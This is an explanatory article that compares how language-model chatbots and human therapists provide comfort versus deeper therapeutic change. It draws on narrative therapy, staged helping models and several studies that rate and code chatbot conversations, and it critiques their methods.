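# Emotional comfort versus deeper change in chatbot support: why language models default to reassurance and struggle with later therapeutic stages

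## Comfort, change and the stages of therapy

Emotional support eases distress in the moment by making a person feel heard, accepted and safe. Therapeutic change is a lasting shift in how someone understands a problem, acts on it or relates to other people. A conversation can provide both, though many kind and useful ones provide only emotional support. The difference has started to matter outside the clinic because people in distress now turn to chatbots built on large language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT. In a study by Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Reframe Your Life Story*, people who talked to seven general-purpose models playing a therapist rated every one higher on reassurance than on changing how they saw themselves or reconnecting them with others.

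Researchers define emotional support differently. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defines it as reducing distress and also helping people understand and work through their difficulties. By that definition, a chatbot that only soothes provides just part of emotional support. The narrower sense, which covers only soothing, is more useful here because it separates soothing from whatever might come after it.

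### Four replies to one message

Suppose someone types, "My sister ignored my birthday, so I clearly don't matter to anyone." A sympathetic listener could answer in at least four ways.

| Kind of reply | Example | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | "You were hoping to hear from her and nothing came. Of course that hurts." | Treats the feeling as understandable |
| Reassurance | "I'm glad you told me. You're not a burden, and there's no rush." | Offers warmth and safety |
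| Endorsement | "She treated you badly. A sister who cared would have called." | Agrees about who is to blame |
| Reframing | "The silence came from one person. Has anyone acted this year as though you did matter?" | Opens another way to understand what happened |

Reassurance is the broadest of these and usually includes some validation. The risk is that validation becomes endorsement, since a line like "you have every right to be angry with her" can be read as either. The listener has heard only one side, and the message doesn't show whether the sister meant the snub or had some other reason, such as illness. Endorsement also leaves the worst part of the sentence, "I don't matter to anyone", unchallenged, and makes it look slightly better supported by implying that the sister really was cruel. Reassurance can contradict that conclusion ("of course you matter!") without addressing the reasoning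 behind it.

Reframing, which psychologists also call cognitive reappraisal, targets a person's reasoning. A helper can offer a new interpretation or ask a question that lets the person find one. Offering one is quicker but riskier, because "maybe she was just busy" is a guess, and someone hurt by their sister may hear it as taking the sister's side.

*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction, sorting what therapists do into ten "moves". Shared understanding covers reflecting, validating and paraphrasing, so long as the therapist adds no new explanation. Interpretation (the therapist's own hypothesis about a pattern) and challenge (testing an assumption or a rigid belief) are separate moves. Five licensed psychologists independently labelled the same therapy transcripts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.65 for shared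 understanding, 0.45 for interpretation and 0.34 for challenge. Challenges were rare, and rare labels tend to lower this statistic, which may explain part of the gap. Still, even experts identified comfort more consistently than the moves meant to shift someone's thinking.

### Why many therapies work in stages

Schools of therapy disagree about what heals clients. *The Typing Cure* (Song, Pendse and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of chatbot users, summarises the dispute. Cognitive-behavioural therapists guide clients through the reasons for ingrained patterns and work towards changing them. Humanistic therapists, following Carl Rogers, emphasise empathy and unconditional acceptance. Narrative and existential therapists help people find new meaning in their experiences. Other researchers look for factors common to all these therapies, chiefly the therapeutic alliance, meaning the trust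 and shared aims between client and therapist. Warmth is therefore more than a preliminary to treatment, and for Rogerian therapists it is close to the central element.

Therapists who work in stages do so mostly for practical reasons. A helper who interprets too soon doesn't yet know enough to be right, and the client has little reason to listen. *Training Undergraduate Students to Use Insight Skills* (Hill, Spangler and colleagues, 2014) summarises a widely taught model that the psychologist Clara Hill built on this idea. In the exploration stage, the helper builds the relationship and draws out the story with open questions, restatements and reflections of feeling. In the insight stage, the helper points out discrepancies, offers interpretations and sometimes talks openly about what is happening between helper and client. In the action stage, they work on change, such as making a decision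 or rehearsing a difficult conversation. With the birthday message, the helper might first ask what the writer had hoped for, then point out the jump from one sister to "anyone", and finally help the writer work out what to say to her.

Insight is the hardest stage to teach because it requires exploration skills and some theory. Hill and colleagues note that earlier training research focused on empathy and reflection, which trainers can drill in half an hour. In one of the group's earlier studies, undergraduates grew steadily more confident while learning exploration skills, lost some of that confidence during insight training, and more than regained it in the action stage.

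When Liu and colleagues adapted Hill's model for chatbots, they replaced the insight stage, where people come to see themselves differently, with a stage called comforting. They reasoned that re-interpreting someone's behaviour and feelings is "both difficult and risky" for supporters without much experience. They also dropped challenging as a skill. This was a sensible precaution, since their supporters were crowdworkers and only 425 of 5,449 applicants had passed the training tutorial. But it meant that a dataset meant to teach machines emotional support deliberately left out the insight stage.

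### Narrative therapy, with one client

Michael White, an Australian family therapist, and David Epston, a New Zealander, developed narrative therapy in the 1980s. In this approach, a story is a series of events linked across time by a plot. Morgan explains in *What is narrative therapy?* that any life contains far more events than one story can use. A person who has decided she is a failure picks out the events that fit. Each one makes the next easier to find, and she stops noticing the events that don't fit. The therapist's job is to help her build an alternative story that she would want to live by.

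Feng and colleagues divided the practice into four stages, each with its own rating: trust building ("reassuring"), problem externalization ("empowering"), re-authoring ("transformative") and re-membering ("reconnecting"). Ruth, an invented client, can go through all four. She is 41, keeps the books for a building firm, and wrote the message about her sister's silence.

During trust building, the therapist asks what happened, who was involved and how it felt, and takes the answers seriously. Ruth says she left her phone face up on the table all Saturday, and that evening she saw that her sister had posted pictures from the beach. A friend had also cancelled on her the month before. "I'm just forgettable," she says. The therapist says that sounds like a long, miserable day and asks when she first began to think of herself that way, without yet disputing that she is forgettable.

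Externalization separates the person from the problem. White and Epston (1990) describe it as encouraging people to treat an oppressive problem as an object, and sometimes as a character, so that it stops looking like a fixed quality of the person. Therapists do much of this through grammar. *Externalising* (Carey and Russell, 2002) shows them turning adjectives into nouns, so that when a client says "I am a depressed person", the therapist asks how long the depression has been influencing them. The client should name the problem. Carey and Russell prefer "the wobbles" to "an anxiety disorder" because people have their own ideas about handling the wobbles but assume that professionals should handle disorders.

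Ruth calls her problem "the Tally" because she keeps count of who has rung her and who hasn't. The therapist asks how the Tally affects her week. Ruth says it stops her ringing people first, because a call she made herself wouldn't count, and it kept her away from her niece's school concert. She mostly wants to be rid of it, but she wants to keep noticing when people treat her carelessly. Carey and Russell say clients are rarely simply for or against a problem. They also insist that externalizing must not excuse what people do, so the therapist asks what it was like for the niece when Ruth missed the concert.

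Re-authoring begins with what White called unique outcomes, events that don't fit the problem story. Ruth mentions in passing that in March a colleague collapsed at work and asked for her by name, and that she sat in the hospital for six hours. The therapist asks what exactly she did, what made her stay, and what that says about what she cares about. The therapist alternates between questions about action and questions about identity, and looks for other episodes, preferably older ones, that belong with the first. Ruth eventually says she is "someone who stays", and the therapist asks what a person who stays might do about the niece.

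A case in the chapter *Re-Authoring Conversations* of White's *Maps of Narrative Practice* (2007) shows why he didn't just tell Ruth in the first five minutes that she is a caring person. Liam, 15, had left school, and his diary was full of entries about suicide. White asked Liam's mother for stories about him. She remembered that when he was eight, he threw a rock through the front window to interrupt his father, who was hitting her. She said this showed courage. Asked whether he could relate to that, Liam said "Nope." White didn't press the compliment. He asked for an earlier story and learned that at six, Liam had shared his lunch with unhappy classmates. Liam accepted "rescuing" as a word for that, and after more questions he came up with his own name for what the stories had in common, "salvaging life". He then agreed to contact a friend he had lost touch with, and did. This is one case,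 told by the man who devised the method, so it is little evidence of how often the method works. It does show the mechanism, since Liam turned down the praise but kept the description he had arrived at himself.

The hyphen in "re-membering" refers to membership. Russell and Carey (2002), in *Re-membering*, trace the word to the anthropologist Barbara Myerhoff and explain White's use of it: each of us has a "club of life" whose members have shaped how we see ourselves, and we can revise each member's standing. Therapists ask first what the other person contributed to the client's life, and then what the client contributed to theirs. Ruth's therapist asks who would be least surprised to hear about the six hours in the hospital. Ruth thinks of Mrs Hale, a neighbour, now dead, whose shopping she carried as a teenager and who taught her double-entry bookkeeping at the kitchen table. The therapist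 asks what Mrs Hale saw in her, and then what the visits meant to Mrs Hale, which Ruth takes longer to answer. Later she decides that her sister can stay in the club, but that her sister's opinion of her will no longer determine how she sees herself.

"Reconnecting", then, can involve someone the client can no longer see, such as Mrs Hale, who is dead. Russell and Carey also allow for authors the client has never met, fictional characters and even cuddly toys. Feng and colleagues' questionnaire similarly covers whether participants considered important relationships, reflected on how others had influenced their values, and thought about how their own actions affect other people. Someone could agree with all of that and still spend the weekend alone, and a chatbot that told Ruth to join a choir might get no credit for it. Reflection can also lead to real contact. In one of Russell and Carey's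 examples, a client's friend is waiting outside to drive him home, and the therapist considers inviting the friend into the next session.

### How fixed is the order?

Feng and colleagues, drawing on the narrative therapist Stephen Madigan, warn that moving to the next stage too early may ruin a client's trust and that staying in one stage too long stalls the therapy. For example, if the therapist had opened with "who would be least surprised by your kindness?", Ruth might well have concluded that yet another person wasn't listening to her.

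But the four-step sequence is more orderly than the tradition it comes from. White introduced the practices years apart. Denborough's survey of White's legacy dates externalizing to 1988–89, re-authoring to 1990 and re-membering conversations to 1997. The publisher's list of the main practices in *Maps of Narrative Practice* includes all three but no separate stage for building trust. Morgan tells readers to treat the practices as a smorgasbord rather than a recipe. The exchange with Liam, who had come only for his mother's sake, began about fifteen minutes into a first meeting and went almost directly to re-authoring. Hill and colleagues likewise teach students not to apply their skills rigidly. The stages are best understood as kinds of work that tend to depend on one another, and a skilled therapist may do two of them in one question or return to the first after an hour.

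### How developers make and steer a general-purpose model

A language model's training has no stages like these. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it isn't yet an assistant. Given Ruth's message, it might continue with three more complaints about sisters, as people on an internet forum would. Developers then tune it on examples of people giving instructions and getting useful answers.

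The next stage is preference training, in which people compare answers and developers adjust the model towards the kind they prefer. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the comparisons first train a second model, called a reward model, which can then score far more answers than people could read. Song and colleagues point out that human raters often disagree, that current techniques treat the disagreement as noise and use the majority preference, and that the company employing the raters largely decides what they should value. Raters judge the answer on the screen, not whether it helped anyone a month later.

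Developers can also steer a model without retraining it by using a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually never sees. It can set a role, a tone, a length or a list of things to avoid. Feng and colleagues gave all the general-purpose models in their experiment a system prompt that cast them as narrative therapy counselors, outlined the four stages and instructed them to keep each reply under 50 words. A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so any leaning that preference training produced remains when the model takes on a role.

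## The experiment that found the gap, and its weak points

Feng and colleagues presented their experiment in November 2025 at EMNLP, a large conference on language technology. They wanted to show that their narrative therapy system could outperform ordinary chatbots. Their finding that ordinary models are better at comforting people than at helping them change came from the comparison group, which limits what it can prove. Researchers studying models' default behavior would have set up the comparison differently, starting with the prompt.

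### Half an hour with a chatbot

Feng and colleagues recruited 200 people aged 18 to 30 through university mailing lists and social media. Half were women, most were students, and 30% had been in therapy before. The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of ten systems without telling them which one they had. Seven were general-purpose models: GPT-4o (OpenAI), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) and four Chinese models (Qwen-2.5, GLM-4-Plus, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao-1.5-pro). Their developers have all released newer models since. The other three were the researchers' own Interactive Narrative Therapist (INT), which runs on GPT-4o and picks a therapeutic stage before writing each reply, and two stripped-down versions of it.

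After hearing a short explanation of narrative therapy, participants talked with their system about a personal difficulty for at least 30 minutes, averaging about 32 exchanges, and then filled in a questionnaire. Nobody in the study talked to a human therapist, and Feng and colleagues report no measure of distress before or after. The ratings therefore reflect how a conversation felt just after it ended, and assessing therapeutic change would require a later check.

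The questionnaire has four statements for each dimension, which participants rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement under "reassuring" is "I felt understood and validated during the conversation." For "empowering", participants rate whether they could see their challenges as external to their identity. "Transformative" covers finding other ways to understand one's story, and "reconnecting" covers thinking about important relationships.

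### Middling on comfort, worse on the rest

These are the average ratings from the people who used each system. The last column is the reassurance score minus the average score for the two later stages.

| System | Reassuring | Empowering | Transformative | Reconnecting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.11 | 2.75 | 2.52 | 2.49 | 0.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.08 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.40 | 0.6 |
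| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.01 | 2.14 | 2.01 | 1.94 | 1.0 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 2.83 | 2.70 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 2.76 | 2.37 | 2.15 | 2.10 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.73 | 2.54 | 2.46 | 2.61 | 0.2 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 2.66 | 2.45 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0.6 |
| INT (the researchers' system) | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.42 | 3.37 | −0.3 |

All seven general-purpose models scored highest on reassurance. If chance alone determined which of the four dimensions each model scored highest on, this would happen about once in 16,000 tries. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the actual cause is much less clear.

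GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini scored just above 3 for reassurance, the midpoint of the five-point scale, so Feng and colleagues are generous in calling the GPT-4o and Claude scores "high". The other four models scored below 3, which means their users leaned slightly towards disagreeing that the system had made them feel supported. In *A randomized controlled trial of a six-session cognitive behavioral treatment*, patients aged 14 to 17 gave the statement "I felt understood by the therapist" an average of 4.43 out of 5. Teenagers at a clinic differ from students trying out a chatbot, and scores from separate studies are never exactly comparable, but a gap of 1.3 points is large on a five-point scale. The models in this experiment were mediocre at comforting users and did worse at every later stage.

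DeepSeek-V3 hardly shows the gap. Its users rated it 2.73 on reassurance and 2.61 on reconnecting, and the difference would have vanished if three of the 20 users had scored reconnecting one point higher. Gemini has the largest gap, with reassurance more than a point above reconnecting. Its reassurance score is close to GPT-4o's, so its gap is larger mostly because it did worse on the other three dimensions.

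Such differences are less convincing if the people within each group disagreed widely with one another. Feng and colleagues write that INT "significantly" outperforms ordinary role-playing, but they report only averages, without significance tests or standard deviations (the usual measure of how far individual answers fall from the average).

Other studies suggest how much the ratings probably vary. The teenagers' answers about feeling understood had a standard deviation of 0.69. Ratings of human psychotherapy sessions collected by Wrightson-Hester, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *An Artificial Therapist (Manage Your Life Online) to Support the Mental Health*, had standard deviations of about 1.05. With 20 people per group, the difference between two averages would have a margin of error of roughly 0.4 to 0.65 points. GPT-4o's lead over Doubao on reassurance, 0.45, falls inside that range,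 and its lead over Claude, 0.03, is far below it, so the ranking of the models is mostly noise. INT's lead over GPT-4o on the transformative dimension, 0.90, exceeds even the wider margin.

### What the prompt told the models to do

All seven general-purpose models were given the same long system prompt, which Feng and colleagues print in full. The prompt outlines the four stages and sets a goal for each. In re-authoring, for instance, the model should "actively mine past exceptional events" for resources the client has overlooked. A model that followed only this outline would at least try all four kinds of work.

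But the prompt also contains response guidelines that describe a different job. The model should have casual daily conversations with users, "like a close friend", in a warm tone. It can ask about interesting parts of their day to keep the atmosphere pleasant. If users are feeling down, it should offer "simple comfort and empathy without delving into professional therapy or diagnosis".

Many participants would have met that condition, since the researchers had asked them to talk about personal challenges. Suppose Ruth tells the model that she is forgettable. If the model only responds kindly, it follows the comfort rule. If it asks her to name the thing that keeps count of who rings her, it follows the list of stages but may break the comfort rule. The comfort rule is also easier to follow because it specifies when it applies and what to do, while the prompt doesn't specify when to move from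 one stage to the next.

Feng and colleagues had told the models to comfort people who felt low. This seriously weakens the claim that models default to reassurance, because a default is what a model does when nobody has told it otherwise. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o and Claude "prioritize emotional support over narrative reshaping skills", but on this evidence, the models may have been doing as instructed.

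GPT-4o's obedience to its prompt doesn't fully explain the result, though. In a follow-up study with 30 participants, its replies averaged 113 words when it played the therapist directly, despite the prompt's 50-word limit. Since it didn't follow the prompt closely on length, it may not have followed the comfort rule closely either. The friendly tone can't be the whole cause, since the researchers' own system is also told to "speak like a caring friend", and its users rated it higher on the later stages. However, the INT prompt that Feng and colleagues print as an example contains no rule against delving into therapy, and it specifies one stage and one kind of question for the next reply.

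A simple control would have been to run the same seven models with only the comfort rule deleted. If the gap had remained, it would have seemed much more likely to be a property of the models. Another group with no system prompt would have come closest to measuring the models' default behavior and to how most people use chatbots. Without those groups, the experiment shows only that seven models from seven developers, given a prompt with competing goals, all comforted their users more than they changed them. This still matters because people who build products on these models often write similar prompts.

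### The gap disappears with simulated clients

The prompt explanation is worth checking against the other half of the experiment, which tested the same models with different clients and a different judge. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o play 260 clients, using background stories from Liu and colleagues' emotional support dataset. Each simulated client talked to each system for at least 35 turns. GPT-4o, in the role of a strict supervisor, then scored the transcripts on the same four dimensions.

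| System | Reassuring | Empowering | Transformative | Reconnecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.34 | 3.52 | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.13 | 3.29 | 3.12 | 2.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.18 | 2.47 | 2.84 | 2.63 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 2.93 | 3.58 | 3.23 | 3.17 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.08 | 3.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.31 | 3.80 | 3.71 | 3.45 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 2.80 | 3.23 | 3.00 | 2.95 |
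| INT | 3.60 | 3.87 | 3.84 | 3.51 |

In GPT-4o's ratings, only Qwen-2.5 has reassurance as its highest score. For GLM, DeepSeek, Doubao and Gemini, reassurance is the lowest of the four scores. Human raters saw the opposite pattern in Gemini. They found it tolerably comforting but almost useless for the later stages, while GPT-4o judged it poor at comfort and better at changing how clients saw themselves.

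A supervisor reading the transcripts did not mark the later stages down, which suggests that the prompt hadn't simply stopped the models from doing anything but comfort. But the clients and the judge changed together, so nobody can tell which change made the gap disappear. Feng and colleagues mostly attribute this to the clients, who they think were too compliant. A simulated Ruth will usually answer when asked what the hospital visit reveals about her, whereas a real client may say "I don't know" and change the subject.

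The criteria also differ, even though the labels match. Participants rated a conversation as empowering if it had helped them separate themselves from their problem and feel more in control. The GPT-4o supervisor's criteria were broader and included helping clients set achievable goals and giving constructive feedback and suggestions. General-purpose assistants often offer goals and suggestions, which may be why five of the seven got their best mark for empowerment. The supervisor also judged the therapist's performance, while participants reported how the conversation had affected them. A supervisor can give credit for a well-phrased question about values even if it doesn't help the person answering it.

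The human ratings deserve more weight on whether people feel comforted or changed, and Feng and colleagues also base their later analysis on them. GPT-4o was the client, the judge and the model underneath the researchers' own system, which is a worrying overlap of roles. Still, the disagreement means that the measured gap depends on who was talking and who was scoring.

### Some statements are easier to agree with

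Even with perfect prompts, the four scores might not be comparable. Participants can agree with "I felt comfortable expressing difficult emotions" after any conversation that wasn't unpleasant. To agree with "I discovered aspects of my experience I hadn't considered before," they need to have discovered something, and half an hour is a short time for that. The wording of the questionnaire could therefore lead to lower scores on the second kind of statement, whoever the therapist was.

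Ratings of human therapists suggest that this happens. Wrightson-Hester and colleagues tested Manage Your Life Online (MYLO), a chatbot that asks curious questions about a user's problem, on 13 young people in Western Australia. They compared MYLO's scores on the Session Impacts Scale, on which clients rate a session's effects on them from 1 to 5, with five sets of results from earlier studies. Two of the subscales come close to the distinction between emotional comfort and deeper change. "Relationship" covers the client's connection with the therapist, and "understanding" covers insight into the problem.

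| Group | Relationship | Understanding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy | 3.11 | 2.60 | 0.51 |
| Cognitive-behavioural therapy | 3.28 | 2.73 | 0.55 |
| Psychodynamic therapy | 3.22 | 2.87 | 0.35 |
| Therapist-delivered CBT, in a comparison with a computer program | 3.43 | 3.03 | 0.40 |
| Computerised CBT | 2.62 | 2.35 | 0.27 |
| MYLO | 2.28 | 2.43 | −0.15 |

Clients of human therapists also reported more connection than insight, by 0.35 to 0.55 points. The seven chatbots in the 2025 experiment had a gap of 0.58, averaging 2.88 on reassurance and 2.30 on the transformative dimension. The comparison is rough because the questionnaires differ, but on these figures the chatbots look much like an average therapist. To call the pattern a special failing of language models, researchers would need to show that trained humans avoid it on the same questionnaire after a half-hour session.

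But statements about making progress aren't always harder to agree with than statements about feeling supported. On the same scale, clients in both groups that received CBT from a therapist rated progress in solving their problems slightly above the relationship (3.36 against 3.28, and 3.44 against 3.43). The pattern also reversed among MYLO's users, though the sample was very small. They reported slightly more understanding than connection, and MYLO's designers had programmed it only to keep asking questions, not to build a relationship.

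The best evidence against the questionnaire explanation comes from INT, Feng and colleagues' own system. Participants filled in the same questionnaire after talking to INT and rated it 3.09 on reassurance, 3.42 on the transformative dimension and 3.37 on reconnecting. If the later-stage statements were too hard to endorse after one session, INT's scores should have been lower on the later stages too.

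General goodwill doesn't explain those scores either. *Evaluation and description in measures of psychotherapy session impact on clients* analysed ratings of 2,414 therapy sessions and found that relationship, understanding and problem-solving scores all correlated highly with broader judgements of how good the session was. A person who enjoys a conversation tends to rate everything about it higher. But INT and GPT-4o got almost the same reassurance score from their respective users (3.09 and 3.11). INT scored higher only on the other three dimensions, by about 0.4 points for empowerment and 0.9 for each of the later stages. Since INT runs on GPT-4o, the ordinary version's low scores can't reflect a fixed limit on what the model can do.

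INT may have scored well partly because its designers built its stages around the same four dimensions that the questionnaire covers. One of their sample questions for the re-membering stage is "How did your grandmother influence the values you hold today?" One of the questionnaire's statements under "reconnecting" is "I reflected on how others have influenced my values and strengths." Anyone who has just answered the question can hardly disagree with the statement. Ruth might well benefit from thinking about Mrs Hale, and the questionnaire is a fair way to check whether a system covered the material. But it is weaker evidence that INT moved people further than an ordinary chatbot in any way they would notice the following week. People also talked with INT for longer in the follow-up study, with 57 turns against 42 for GPT-4o, which gave it more time to complete its stages.

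### Counting innovative moments

Because ratings have these problems, Feng and colleagues also measured innovative moments in what participants said during the conversation. An innovative moment is something a client says or does that departs from the problem-dominated story they usually tell about themselves. The idea grew out of White's unique outcomes. In *Tracking novelties in psychotherapy process research*, Gonçalves, Ribeiro and colleagues (2011) turned it into a coding system for transcripts from any kind of therapy.

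Feng and colleagues use six types, arranged in two levels. At Level 1, clients get some distance from the problem. At Level 2, they talk about change in themselves. The examples are what Ruth might say about the Tally, her name for her habit of counting who has rung her.

| Type | What the client does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action I | Acts against the problem | "I rang my sister on Sunday without waiting for her to go first." |
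| Reflection I | Understands the problem in a new way | "The Tally never counts the people who do turn up." |
| Protest I | Objects to the problem or to those who support it | "I'm sick of it deciding who I'm allowed to ring." |
| Action II | Carries a good result into the future or another part of life | "I'm going to do the same at work and ask people to lunch." |
| Reflection II | Describes how she has changed, or why | "I used to sulk for a week. This time I was over it by Monday." |
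| Protest II | Asserts her own needs and rights | "I'm allowed to want people to remember me." |

Trained coders marked up ten randomly chosen sessions per system without knowing which system had produced them. Their agreement was good, between 0.77 and 0.81 where 1 is perfect. The researchers then calculated the *salience* of each type, which is the share of the conversation it takes up:

salience = client words in innovative moments ÷ all words from client and therapist together

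The therapist's words always count in the denominator of that fraction and never in the numerator, so a therapist can raise the score by writing less. Gonçalves and colleagues avoided some of this problem by letting an innovative moment include the therapist's turns, so long as the client accepts and develops what the therapist said.

The effect is large at the reply lengths seen in the follow-up study, where GPT-4o wrote 113.0 words per reply and its users wrote 31.5. If 12 of those 31.5 words belong to an innovative moment, salience is 12 ÷ 144.5, or 8.3%. If the client writes the same message but the therapist writes only 66.1 words, INT's average, salience rises by 48% to 12 ÷ 97.6, or 12.3%.

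Total salience in the main experiment was 21.9% for GPT-4o and 29.7% for INT, a relative increase of 36% that shorter replies alone could explain.

The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. At the follow-up study's word counts, GPT-4o's users wrote 21.8% of the words in their conversations. For total salience to reach 21.9%, every word they typed, even greetings, would have had to belong to an innovative moment. The word counts and the salience scores come from different groups of people, and GPT-4o's replies may have been shorter in the main experiment. The coding rules also allow one passage to count as both an action and a reflection, which can raise the total. Whatever the explanation, the absolute percentages aren't reliable.

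A better comparison is the proportion of innovative moments that belong to Level 2. Both levels are measured as percentages of the whole conversation, so the length of the therapist's replies cancels out. For GPT-4o, Level 1 makes up 11.0% of the conversation and Level 2 makes up 10.8%, so the Level 2 share is 50%. For INT, the figures are 10.3% and 19.4%, a share of 65%. INT's advantage is smaller by this measure but remains, and the users' words support the claim that it drew out more talk of change.

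The same calculation fits poorly with the idea that ordinary models get stuck at comfort. Feng and colleagues link Level 1 to the first two therapeutic stages and Level 2 to the last two. On that reading, people talking to the seven general-purpose models did 44% to 50% of their innovative talking at the later-stage level, yet they rated those models 2.0 to 2.6 on the transformative dimension. The two measures don't track each other closely among the researchers' own systems either. With the most stripped-down version of INT, 62% of users' innovative talking was at Level 2, but they rated it 2.65 for transformation, barely above GPT-4o.

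### How human therapy compares

The chatbot figures look stranger next to coded transcripts from real therapy. Drüge, Staeck and colleagues (2023), in *Innovative moments in low-intensity, telephone-based cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression*, coded 94 sessions with ten patients. Level 1 moments made up 6.8% of all words spoken and Level 2 moments 3.0%. In the first session, eight of the ten patients had little or no Level 2 talk. Participants in the chatbot experiment supposedly reached 10.8% Level 2 talk in their first and only session with GPT-4o.

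The two studies were probably counting somewhat different things, though it's possible that half an hour with a chatbot opens people up faster than weeks of phone calls with a therapist. Drüge and colleagues' patients had depression, an established problem against which change could be identified. A student who has had a rough term and says she wants to make new friends may be describing ordinary life. Gonçalves and colleagues require coders to agree on a list of the client's problems before they mark anything, because an innovative moment exists only by contrast with an established pattern. Walking away from a difficult situation may be part of the problem for a client with an anxiety disorder, but an innovation for someone facing violence at home. A single conversation gives coders little evidence for deciding which it is.

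The researchers also left out the type of moment most closely linked to recovery. In reconceptualization, which Drüge and colleagues place at Level 3, a client describes both what has changed and how it came about. Ruth might say that she stopped waiting for calls once she noticed how much the waiting was hurting her niece. Patients who said more such things in one session tended to have fewer symptoms of depression at the next, though the link was weak, explaining about 5% of the variation. Drüge and colleagues found no significant link between improvement over the whole treatment and any level of innovative moment, but ten patients are too few to rule one out.

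INT does better on one detail, Feng and colleagues' Action II category, which rose from 4.2% of the conversation with GPT-4o to 8.7% with INT, more than shorter replies would produce. Action II covers much of the same ground as what Gonçalves and colleagues called performing change, in which clients carry what they have gained into new plans and relationships. In three small studies that Gonçalves and colleagues reviewed, performing change and reconceptualization distinguished successful therapies from unsuccessful ones, while action, reflection and protest appeared in both. But Gonçalves and colleagues counted a plan as performing change only if the client also described a meaningful change already under way. In the studies they reviewed, such moments tended to appear from the middle of treatment onwards.

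## What current models do, turn by turn

Researchers can use ratings and innovative moments to judge a model by its effect on the person talking to it. They can also label each of the model's replies by what it does. Two groups did this with 2026 models. One found that the models seldom asked questions, while the other found that they asked far more questions than human therapists do. In both studies, the models did more than comfort people.

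### One message, one reply

In *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026) sent 54 messages about everyday troubles to each of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and collected 162 replies. They used no system prompt, so the models were not told to comfort anyone or act as a therapist. Feng and colleagues' experiment had no group without such instructions.

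The same three models had written the messages on request. Some were raw venting, some asked for comfort or perspective, and some asked for practical help. Two clinically trained coders, who didn't know which model had written which reply, then classified the parts of each reply by function.

| What the reply contains | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Validation, empathy, reassurance or encouragement | 89.5% |
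| Suggestions aimed at the feeling, such as calming techniques, self-compassion or reframing | 84.6% |
| Interpretation of why the feeling arose or what it means | 67.3% |
| Practical suggestions about the situation | 49.4% |
| Exploration: questions and prompts for reflection | 35.2% |
| A name for an emotion the user hadn't mentioned | 32.1% |

Nearly all the replies offered comfort, but few offered only comfort. Two-thirds also offered some explanation of the person's feelings. It is harder to say how often the models reframed a problem, because the second category combines reframing with calming techniques.

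The percentages also measure only whether a reply contains a given type of response, so one sentence of interpretation at the end of a long, soothing reply counts as much as four paragraphs of it. The two coders settled their categories by discussion without calculating how often they had agreed, so the exact figures are less reliable than the large differences between them.

The models differed widely in how often they invited exploration. Claude did so in about two-thirds of its replies and Gemini in fewer than one in ten. The overall average implies a rate of roughly a third for GPT-5.5. Without Gemini, the average would be about half. Gemini more often told people what they felt, introducing new emotion words in more than half of its replies (also inferred from the average), compared with about a fifth for each of the others.

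Gemini 2.5 Pro is the oldest of the three models and the only one that was also in the 2025 experiment, where it had the widest gap between reassurance and the later stages. A habit of telling people why they feel or act as they do would fit that result. But only 20 people talked to Gemini in that experiment, and the prompt was different.

### Supplying a meaning or drawing it out

Suppose Ruth, the bookkeeper whose sister ignored her birthday, sends her message to a model. To go beyond comfort, the model could offer her an interpretation, such as "You feel abandoned, probably because you've always had to earn people's attention." Or it could try to draw one out of her by asking, "When the phone stayed quiet, what did you decide that meant?"

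Notsu and colleagues concluded that the models supplied meaning more often than they elicited it. Therapists usually do the opposite, helping clients gradually work out what their feelings mean. One danger of supplying meaning is that the explanation is a guess based on a single message. Ruth may never have had to earn anyone's attention, but if she accepts the explanation, it becomes part of how she describes her life.

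A correct guess can fail too. Liam, the teenager in White's case, rejected the word "courage" when White offered it and kept "salvaging life", his own phrase. A therapist who reviewed chatbot transcripts for another study said that people are more likely to believe conclusions they reach on their own.

Supplying meaning may still help. Notsu and colleagues cite experiments in which putting a feeling into words made it less intense, and some people don't have the words. A model can also offer a label as a guess, which gives Ruth something to react to and lets her decide whether it fits. And people don't always want to explore. Someone who needs help wording an email to a landlord would find "what does this bring up for you?" maddening, so a model that explored in every reply would be worse than one that explored in half of them.

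The study's design also limits this finding. Drawing out a meaning takes at least two turns, and Notsu and colleagues recorded only one, so a model that answers first and asks later would look the same as one that never asks. The model-written messages may also have left less to ask about than real ones, since language models tend to write in full sentences that name the emotion.

If the finding holds for longer conversations, it might partly explain why models scored poorly on the transformative dimension in the 2025 ratings even though they interpret so much. The questionnaire asked people whether they had discovered something about their experience, and someone who reads a ready-made interpretation may learn something new without feeling that they discovered it. Nobody has tested this explanation.

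### Therapists answering the same messages

*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) includes human replies for comparison, which Notsu and colleagues did not have. The researchers scripted two scenarios, one about a man caught between his girlfriend and his parents and one about depression and social anxiety that led to suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists typed replies to every message, and seven chatbots received the same messages in May 2024.

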